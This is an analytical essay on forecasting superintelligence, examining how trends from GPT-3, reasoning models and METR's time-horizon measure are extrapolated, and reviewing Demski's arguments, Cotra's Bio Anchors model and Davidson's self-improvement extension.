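# From GPT-3 to superintelligence: how forecasts cross breakthroughs that nobody has made yet

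## The inference from language models to superintelligence, and its missing step

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that would outperform individual experts and even large human organisations at most cognitive tasks. People who forecast its arrival usually measure how fast existing AI systems have improved and extrapolate. They rely above all on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a passage. Many of these forecasters also accept that today's methods may stop short of superintelligence and that someone would then have to invent better ones. In that case, they are using the progress of one design to predict the arrival of another that nobody can yet describe. Forecasters disagree about what, if anything, justifies this inference.

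### GPT-3 and what came after it

A common starting point is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). OpenAI trained it on the single task of predicting the next word in a stretch of text. The model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. Training it took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or arithmetic operations.

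The finished model was surprisingly capable with no further training. Brown and colleagues described a task in the prompt, often with 10 to 100 worked examples, and had the model continue the text. GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, with no examples and 71.2% with several. The higher score was a record, even compared with models that other researchers had trained specially for such questions. GPT-3 could also do some three-digit arithmetic, but it did little better than chance on a hard test of whether one sentence implies another.

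GPT-3 worked in much the same way as its predecessor, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text rather than 570. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from size, and that several expected the trend to hold for much larger models. This is an early and modest form of the inference, since it extends only from models of one kind to bigger models of the same kind.

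Brown and colleagues were more guarded about their own method. They wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits" and named some likely remedies: learning goals from human judgements, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a system for good outputs), and adding images to the text.

In 2022 OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on people's ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to call a calculator, a search engine and a translation system at useful points in a text, using a handful of demonstrations of each tool.

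Developers next built reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning, and also when it used more computation on each problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a version of its R1 model with rewards only for correct answers and proper format, and with no human-written reasoning to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the model still developed habits such as checking its own work.

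In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that these later stages of training have begun to use more computation than next-word prediction. Among recent feats, they list AI runs that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and others that generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. This is a large advance from three-digit arithmetic in six years, but much of it depends on methods that GPT-3 did not have, so it cannot be credited to scaling alone.

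### The terms of the forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that performs most cognitive work about as well as skilled humans. Genewein and colleagues instead set the bar at the median human. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models under human direction, defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

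Superintelligence is far above any of these. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the idea by imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data and the computation that went into training. In its simplest form, with computation alone, it reads

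L(C) = E + k · C^(−α)

where L is the error, C the training computation, E a floor that no amount of computation removes, and k and α constants that researchers fit to results. Each doubling of C cuts the error above the floor by the same fraction. With α at an illustrative 0.05, the cut is about 3.4%. The curve describes errors in prediction, and how those translate into general intelligence is, as Sarma and colleagues note, unclear.

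Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) examined more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The rate is not settled, since *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates ranging from factors of 3 to 60 a year.

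Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly gains from cheaper hardware (1.5 times), growing investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times) to get 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase each year. Ten such years would give a factor of ten billion. The measure is convenient because it combines computation and algorithmic progress in a single number, but it assumes that a given algorithmic improvement always substitutes for the same multiple of computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) builds this measure into its model, and lists as a weakness of the data that current estimates assume algorithmic gains are the same at every scale.

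### Evolutions and paradigm shifts

In the present paradigm, as Genewein and colleagues describe it, developers train a large transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, to predict human-produced data. They then fine-tune it in several stages, freeze its parameters, and improve its performance in use with longer reasoning, retrieved documents and tools. Genewein and colleagues write that there is "relatively broad consensus that this is insufficient to reach human-level AGI", though they cite no survey. The claim applies only to the present paradigm, without the capabilities that researchers are now trying to add: near-unlimited context, learning that continues after deployment, and sound decision-making in interactive settings.

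Genewein and colleagues call these additions evolutions of the paradigm, because very large research communities already work on them with frontier-scale models. They expect AGI to require some of these evolutions. A paradigm shift is a more dramatic change, such as a completely new architecture or a new way of optimising a network. Their examples, which they say are speculative, include spiking artificial neurons on brain-like hardware, and training with reinforcement learning from the start instead of text prediction. They think shifts will probably come when the evolutions reach their limits. They call predicting the shifts and their effects "near impossible", so they spend most of their discussion on evolutions.

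Sarma and colleagues call it "arguably the central disagreement" in the field whether existing architectures will reach AGI with more computation and data or whether AGI requires fundamentally new approaches. Even the optimists in their account expect incremental improvements to the architecture along the way. There can therefore be a broad consensus that additions are needed, because nearly everyone expects some and the disagreement is over how large they must be. Genewein and colleagues see some theoretical reason to think that the paradigm, including its evolutions, could reach superintelligence, though they call the arguments incomplete.

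All this is harder because people can't readily tell an evolution from a paradigm shift. The DeepMind criterion depends on whether a large community of researchers is already working on an invention, not on the invention itself, so the answer can change from year to year. The classification varies even within a few paragraphs, as Genewein and colleagues offer explicit world models (internal simulations of how an environment behaves) as a possible paradigm shift and shortly afterwards discuss robust internal world models among the evolutions.

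The transformer shows the same trouble in hindsight. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Earlier systems used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and carry a running memory. Because that memory faded, researchers had already added attention, a mechanism that connects each word directly to the others. Judged by its ancestry, the transformer was this existing design with the recurrence removed. As the tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the change let computers process all the words of a passage in parallel during training, though the computation required grows with the square of the passage's length. The new model beat the best previous English-to-German results by just over two points on BLEU, the standard translation score.

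*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares how much computation small transformers and small LSTMs (the standard recurrent network when the transformer appeared) needed to reach the same error when trained at a range of sizes. For an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. For a harder one it needed 29 times as much, and the paper estimates a gap of about 77 times at the computation levels of 2017. A company with a data centre would therefore have measured a much larger gain from the transformer than a researcher with a few processors.

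Observers also disagree about whether reasoning models were a breakthrough. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, treats o1 as an extension of a trick from 2022, when users found that models did better if told to think step by step. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) trace the idea further back, to poker and Go programs that played better when they searched during a game. By contrast, *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "transformative post-training paradigm", and *o1 a technical primer* credits o1 with removing "one of the last hard barriers to AGI". Under the DeepMind definition, reasoning models should count as an evolution, because Brown and colleagues had named reinforcement learning as a next step in 2020. Yet OpenAI reported that the constraints on scaling o1's training differ substantially from those on scaling text prediction.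 Even though o1's methods had precedents, nobody could have predicted its exam results from GPT-3's scaling curve.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists the transformer, human feedback and step-by-step reasoning together as landmark discoveries and asks how much of a new paradigm AGI needs. Treating novelty as a matter of degree seems right. Sceptics then have to say how new the paradigm must be before they can conclude that AGI is far off, and optimists can claim that the trend has survived earlier paradigm shifts only if they count the transformer as one.

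### The inference in numbered form

Stripped down, the argument runs like this:

1. Since GPT-3, AI systems have improved at a measurable rate as developers added computation and better methods.
2. The improvement will continue.
3. If it continues, it will reach superintelligence.

The inference starts from the record of improvement in language models and concludes that superintelligence will come, often by a predicted date. It is missing a bridging premise, which is that what present systems do is a guide to what future, differently built systems will do. Without that premise, the record is evidence only about the kinds of systems it already includes. Sarma and colleagues make the general point that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot foresee breakthroughs or plateaus.

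The third step also needs justification, because a quantity can improve forever without passing a given mark. In the scaling law above, for example, the error keeps falling but never gets below E.

People supply the bridging premise, or refuse it, in five ways:

- Present methods will suffice, together with the evolutions already under way, so there is no gap to bridge.
- Past trends already include breakthroughs that nobody saw coming, so whoever extends the trend has counted the future ones as well (Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast Bio Anchors is the best-known model in this spirit).
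- AI systems will find the missing ideas themselves once they are good enough at research.
- General facts about intelligence and computing make superintelligence foreseeable, though its date and design are not.
- Nothing adequate supports the premise, and the inference fails.

Which of these looks best depends a good deal on how many ideas are missing, a question that the researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski have debated.

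### Possible, coming, and coming by a date

The conclusion needs taking apart as well, because people run three claims together under it.

One claim is that superintelligence is possible, which hardly depends on GPT-3. Genewein and colleagues point out that operators can copy a digital system exactly, speed it up, and pool what its copies learn. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems count. In their view, it would be hard to deny that millions of human-level systems running at many times human speed were already a superintelligence.

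The claim that superintelligence will come is stronger than the claim that it can exist. It also requires that the research succeed, that people keep funding it, and that no law, war or shortage stops it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that for the scaling route, the central question may be whether the growth in money, energy and hardware can continue through many more orders of magnitude.

Forecasting a date also requires estimating the rate of progress and when whatever ideas are missing will arrive. Dates are uncertain even for targets nearer than superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the medians had been 2060 and 2164.

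The claims nest, so their probabilities can only fall along the way:

P(it comes by a given date) ≤ P(it ever comes) ≤ P(it is possible)

Somebody could consistently assign these claims probabilities of 10%, 70% and 99%. A flaw in language models may be a reason to expect superintelligence later, but not a reason to think it impossible. Similarly, showing that physics permits superintelligence doesn't show that it will arrive by 2035. The bridging premise matters most to the dated claim, which depends on when an invention will arrive as well as whether it will.

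## The view that present methods will suffice

The most direct answer to the problem of the missing step is to argue that large neural networks will reach superintelligence through incremental improvements already under way. Forecasters would then not have to predict a paradigm shift.

### From the scaling hypothesis to 2026

The classic statement of this view is Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which appeared soon after GPT-3. The hypothesis is that intelligence consists of simple neural units and simple learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a very large scale. If this is right, researchers don't need to design reasoning or abstraction into the network, because both appear once the network is big enough and its training problems are hard enough.

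Gwern uses arithmetic as an example. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, so with little training, memorising works well. But the internet contains far more sums. As the data grows, a memorising network needs more room and still misses cases, while the procedure stays the same size. Eventually the simplest way to predict the text is to do the addition. Gwern thought the same pressure explained how GPT-3 had learned to pick up new tasks from a few examples.

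Gwern had expected returns to scale to start diminishing at around 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 passed that size with no visible bend in its scaling curves, and two years later Gwern reported that they still had not bent. GPT-3's crudeness was also encouraging, because its old design and single simple training task left plenty to improve. Gwern called GPT "not the whole picture, but a big part" of AGI, so even the original hypothesis was broader than next-word prediction. The hypothesis was also weak at predicting dates, since Gwern admitted that nothing in the standard benchmark scores would have led anyone to expect GPT-3's inventiveness.

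*Larger language models may disappoint you*, an early sceptical essay, predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way GPT-3 was not. They would produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, but this would achieve little. This looks like a bad prediction now, although the models that exceeded it were trained with reinforcement learning as well as being larger.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the hypothesis into a dated forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He added up the growth in training computation and the gains from better algorithms and "unhobbling", his term for letting a model use its abilities more fully through tools or step-by-step reasoning. He concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible. Because he included unhobbling, he was claiming that scale would suffice with additions of a familiar kind, which is easier to defend than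 the earlier claim that scale alone would suffice.

By late 2026, some forecasts gave very short timelines. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as saying that the intelligence explosion seems to be coming in 2027 "after all", but reports that most people in his circle still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027 but warns against treating it as the baseline. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for the industry to slow down, which makes most sense if he expects its methods to keep working. These forecasts depend heavily on AI speeding up AI research, so they are not based on scale alone.

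The most direct recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR said it was not confident in this conclusion, having changed its mind about the obstacles several times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the judgement. Even if the judgement is right, it doesn't show that present methods will lead to superintelligence, because it covers only 12 months.

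### Demski's ladder and the human-data ceiling

Abram Demski gives a simpler version of the argument in his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* He grades language models by school level:

- GPT-1 (June 2018): elementary school
- GPT-2 (February 2019): middle school
- GPT-3 (June 2020): high school
- GPT-4 (March 2023): undergraduate, in all subjects at once
- Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model (March 2024): graduate school, again in all subjects

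If AI keeps improving at a similar pace, it should soon pass the best humans in every field. Demski thought it would be an odd coincidence for progress to stop right around human level.

The grades are rough, as he says, since GPT-4 did very well on the mathematics SAT but still made elementary mistakes in arithmetic. They are also unevenly spaced, at intervals of 8, 16, 33 and 12 months.

Benson-Tilsen's objection is more serious. The models learned from text that people wrote, so it is not surprising that they level off near human ability. A perfect imitator of human writing would write like a human. Demski accepts this and says it invalidates his argument as it stands.

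He replies that developers have already changed the training twice, and that each change raised the limit on what a model can do. A model that only imitates can at best do what people produce a lot of data for. Training on human feedback raises the limit to what people can recognise as better or worse, since most of us can judge a good proof or novel that we couldn't have written. (In practice the limit is lower, because the raters are often in a hurry and the model learns their judgement imperfectly.) Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the method behind reasoning models, replaces the human judge with an automatic test. The limit is then whatever can be tested, and Demski points out that "we can test performance far above human level".

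I find this convincing as an answer to the objection, but the difficulty then lies in tasks that nobody can test quickly. Demski relies on "some amount of generalization" from the testable tasks to the rest. He also reports that when he asked models to prove new theorems, the proofs contained basic logical errors, and newer versions only made the errors harder to spot.

Another participant objected that whenever Demski explained away one shortcoming, another that nobody had thought of would appear. Demski answered that researchers who fail at improving capabilities can try again, so they don't need a general solution in advance. He also doubts that the method inherently needs vast amounts of data. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers trained transformers to GPT-2's level on about as much language as a person encounters. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2's level is far below a person's.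 The result shows that some of the inefficiency was avoidable, but not how much.

### How METR measures time horizons

School grades are poorly suited to precise extrapolation, partly because the scale ends just where the forecast gets interesting. METR's time horizon is an alternative measure with no upper limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs.

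METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. (Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.) It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success. One way to write such a curve is

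p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives 80%.

Task length is a sensible measure because agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step, as METR wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. METR means work like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

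The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set of tasks. METR later enlarged the set, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours on the new one in March 2026. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

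### The extrapolation

Suppose that the horizon was exactly 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every d months. After t months it will be

H(t) = 16 × 2^(t/d) hours

A work-year of 2,000 hours (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) is 125 times as long as 16 hours, or about seven doublings (2^7 = 128). Seven doublings take 28 months at four months each, which gives a date of mid-2028, or 49 months at seven months each, which gives spring 2030.

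METR's own extrapolation is vaguer. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* says AI agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if recent trends hold.

We can already check roughly which pace is closer. By November 2026, the fast pace would have produced a horizon of 64 hours and the slow one about 35. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. If Todd meant 50% success, his estimate favours the slow pace. But I wouldn't rely on this comparison, because he inferred the figure from Anthropic's general capability index rather than from long tasks, and the starting figure of 16 hours was only a lower bound.

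### Success half the time

An AI system that fails half its tasks isn't much of a substitute for a human worker. Naam reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Mythos Preview, a quarter of its 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, for which the gap was proportionally a little wider.

With horizons of 16 and 4 hours, β in the formula is 1, and the odds of success are the 16-hour horizon divided by the length of the task. The same curve puts 99% reliability at about 10 minutes. That figure is only an illustration, because METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would take many more very short tasks to measure. If the curve kept its shape, 99% reliability on year-long tasks would come more than two years after 50% reliability at the fast pace, and nearly four years after it at the slow pace.

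METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so a stricter standard delays the date without stopping the growth. Users can also run a model several times and keep the attempts that work, if they can recognise them, but this can only help on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

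### The end of the ruler

The starting point is itself uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the original tasks took humans between one second and 16 hours, so a model with a 16-hour time horizon is at the top of the range they cover.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that large is 1.2 doublings and would move the dates above by five to eight months. He could not test whether METR had used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time itself.

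Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take 30. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which made some of the early growth easier to achieve. However, growth from GPT-5 to Mythos Preview was fast even though it took place entirely above that easier range.

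METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes far longer tasks than its earlier set. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially on the new set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is the best reply to the objection that the trend was about to run out of data, though it applies only to checkable tasks.

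### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks, unlike most jobs, are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. The human completion times also come from people new to the project, and an insider may be much faster, up to ten times by an estimate Naam cites. METR acknowledges all of this and reports that agents do worse on messier tasks.

Naam compares the chart with records of how AI companies use their own models. He finds that the horizon at 80% success is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He argues that the gap between these figures and the forecasts is growing.

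OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is less gloomy. It estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months, if the mix of tasks stayed similar. Naam looked at a different level of success and a shorter period, June to October. Perhaps both are right, and agents are getting better at long tasks while still failing too often at short ones.

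The starting point makes a large difference to the date:

| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success, METR's tasks, March 2026 | 7.0 | mid-2028 | spring 2030 |
| 4 hours at 80%, METR's tasks, March 2026 | 9.0 | early 2029 | mid-2031 |
| 3 hours at nearly 50%, OpenAI's research, October 2026 | 9.4 | late 2029 | spring 2032 |
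| 16 minutes at 80%, OpenAI's research as adjusted by Naam, October 2026 | 12.9 | early 2031 | spring 2034 |

(The third row uses the middle of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour range.) This is somewhat reassuring for defenders of the trend. Naam concedes that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings, and the whole table spans about six years. But that reassurance depends on messy work improving as fast as tidy work. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different levels, which gives that assumption limited support.

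Tasks that depend on judgement are the harder case. For its November update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Demski's raised ceiling does not help with such tasks, because it applies only where there are tests.

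### A year of work and superintelligence

Even if the calculation is right, it predicts a system that succeeds about half the time at software tasks that would take one newcomer a year. Superintelligence has to outperform large organisations at most cognitive tasks. It isn't clear where that would fall on METR's scale, because much of an organisation's work can be divided among people, and METR deliberately doesn't count such work as a long task.

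Holders of the view answer that a digital worker differs from a single employee. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and a company can run many copies at once. Most holders also expect such systems to speed up AI research, so they care less about when systems reach a work-year than about what follows. Sarma and colleagues set a much lower threshold, suggesting that the assumptions behind longer timelines need revision if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own. A two-week project takes 80 working hours, a length the extrapolation reaches between December 2026 and mid-2027.

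The view also depends on this growth in time horizons continuing. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, put the growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of the computing budget, so developers could increase it very quickly. Once it takes up a sizable share, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

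Demski thinks that investment in computing can't keep growing exponentially beyond 2030 without something quite extreme happening, and that this growth may be hard to sustain after 2028. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by then, he expects the chance of it arriving in any given year to fall sharply. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, they reach year-long tasks before investment slows. With a doubling time of seven months, they get there just as the money that drove the trend is running short.

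## The view that unknown breakthroughs are already counted in the trend

If language models stall before they reach superintelligence, somebody will have to find a better method. Some forecasters think this would hardly change their predicted dates. They concede that nobody can foresee a particular invention, but argue that past progress also came from unforeseen inventions. On this view, extending the trend already allows for future breakthroughs without having to name them.

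### From Kurzweil's machines to the human brain

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this argument about computing hardware. He plotted how much calculation a fixed sum of money bought over the twentieth century. The line rose roughly exponentially through five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Each improved quickly and then slowed as it neared its limits, and engineers moved on to the next. Someone with the figures in 1930 could have extended the line without being able to describe an integrated circuit. Kurzweil expected another technology to replace integrated circuits in the same way.

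This view rests on a sound statistical idea. An insurer can predict the number of house fires quite well without knowing which houses will burn. The same is true of useful inventions if they arrive at random and independently, provided there are enough of them. If researchers make an average of 100 per decade, nearly every decade will bring between 80 and 120, so the average is a good forecast. If they average only four, a decade may easily bring one or eight. The argument therefore works well when progress is the sum of many small inventions, but badly when progress depends on one in particular.

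The argument also suits hardware because calculations per second measure the same thing on relays and chips. Intelligence has no comparable unit, although effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation, is an attempt to provide one.

Kurzweil and others used the hardware trend to predict when AGI would arrive. They estimated the computing power of the human brain and asked when a machine that powerful would cost, say, $1,000 or $10,000. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists some of the resulting predictions. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil predicted the late 2020s.

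Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought such forecasts were too early. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that even with a computer that could run a brain-like program, someone still has to find the program. She set out to estimate how much computation that search would take.

### Bio Anchors: the computation needed

Cotra's forecast, usually called Bio Anchors, is for "transformative AI". She defines this as AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Such AI might lack some human abilities, so it need not be AGI, let alone superintelligence. As a proxy for when it would arrive, Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train a single model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it.

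Cotra began by estimating how much computation the brain performs. It has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, each of which fires about once a second. If each firing is worth one to ten arithmetic operations, the brain performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra multiplied this by ten because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, as cameras are compared with eyes. She therefore estimated that running the model would take 10^16 FLOP per second.

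Training it costs far more. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used a formula that can be written as

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. H is the horizon, the number of subjective seconds of activity needed to tell whether a change to the model has helped. N is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model.

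Take a horizon of about nine hours, or 3 × 10^4 seconds. Cotra's median for horizons of this kind was 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which implies about 10^14 examples:

10^16 × (3 × 10^4) × 10^14 = 3 × 10^34

The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty. A model can learn to write grammatical sentences from feedback on each word, but learning to master a new profession might take examples that each last months. She therefore made three estimates with different horizons, and added three others that rest on different biological comparisons:

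| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a human brain's development to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback comes within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Horizons are long, but the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback takes hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
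| Long horizon | Feedback typically takes about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Even the evolution anchor is too low | not estimated | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, the oddest of the anchors, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's, performing 10^4 FLOP per second. Over roughly 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^41 FLOP.

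She also removed the lowest estimates, because if a training run no bigger than those of 2020 could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have done it already. The remaining estimates still covered about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), she told Filan. The middle of the distribution is around the medium-horizon anchor, which is about 11 orders of magnitude above the computation used for GPT-3.

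### Bio Anchors: when developers can pay for it

The rest of the model is about how soon developers could cross that distance. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises the three trends that Cotra used:

- **Spending.** Developers increase their budgets rapidly until 2025. After that, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the GDP of the richest country.
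- **Chip prices.** The price of a given amount of computation halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- **Algorithms.** The computation required halves every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

These limits matter a lot for an argument about unknown inventions. For the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra capped algorithmic improvement at a factor of 1,000 over the rest of the century. Researchers have since estimated that algorithms for language models improve threefold each year, a rate that would reach the cap in a little over six years.

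Cotra combined the trends with the anchors and estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that these figures had been close to her overall view at the time.

### How the model treats breakthroughs

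Cotra distinguished steady, incremental progress in algorithms, which makes training cheaper, from "breakthrough" progress, which makes a training run broadly feasible when it would otherwise be impossible or astronomically expensive.

The yearly improvement in algorithms covers the first kind. The second kind matters most in the last row of the table, where the methods of 2020 would need more computation than the model's range includes. Cotra assumed that in this case nobody would develop transformative AI for the rest of the century. She called this assumption "somewhat conservative", and it means her probabilities leave out any breakthrough that would make transformative AI possible anyway. According to Epoch AI, she also thought the model underestimated the chances over longer periods, because researchers would probably find routes that did not depend on scaling the methods of 2020.

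Bio Anchors depends less on unknown breakthroughs than one might expect. Cotra gave about a 90% chance that existing methods would work given enough computation. In most of her scenarios, new ideas make transformative AI arrive sooner, but it would eventually arrive without them.

Her main argument for the 90% was that machine learning had already done far better than evolution at some tasks. By her estimate, training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about as much computation as all the world's nervous systems perform in less than a second. If artificial training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a primitive jellyfish. She thought one could defend a 25% chance that all the anchors were too low, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

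This argument is reasonable for the skills that AlphaStar has, but weaker for abilities that machine learning models had hardly begun to show in 2020, such as learning a complex new skill quickly. Cotra accepted that models had not clearly displayed this ability, and thought they might simply be too small.

### Davidson's extension

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version that included recursive self-improvement. With his model's starting figures, doubling the inputs to software research (people and computation) eventually yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency. AI systems that can do part of the research add to those inputs, which leads to better systems that do more of the research.

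This gives a cause for continued breakthroughs, whereas Kurzweil had only a trend line. New ideas keep coming because people keep putting more effort into finding them, so the pace should drop if the effort stops growing. The argument also assumes that a doubling of effort will yield about as much in future as it did in the past.

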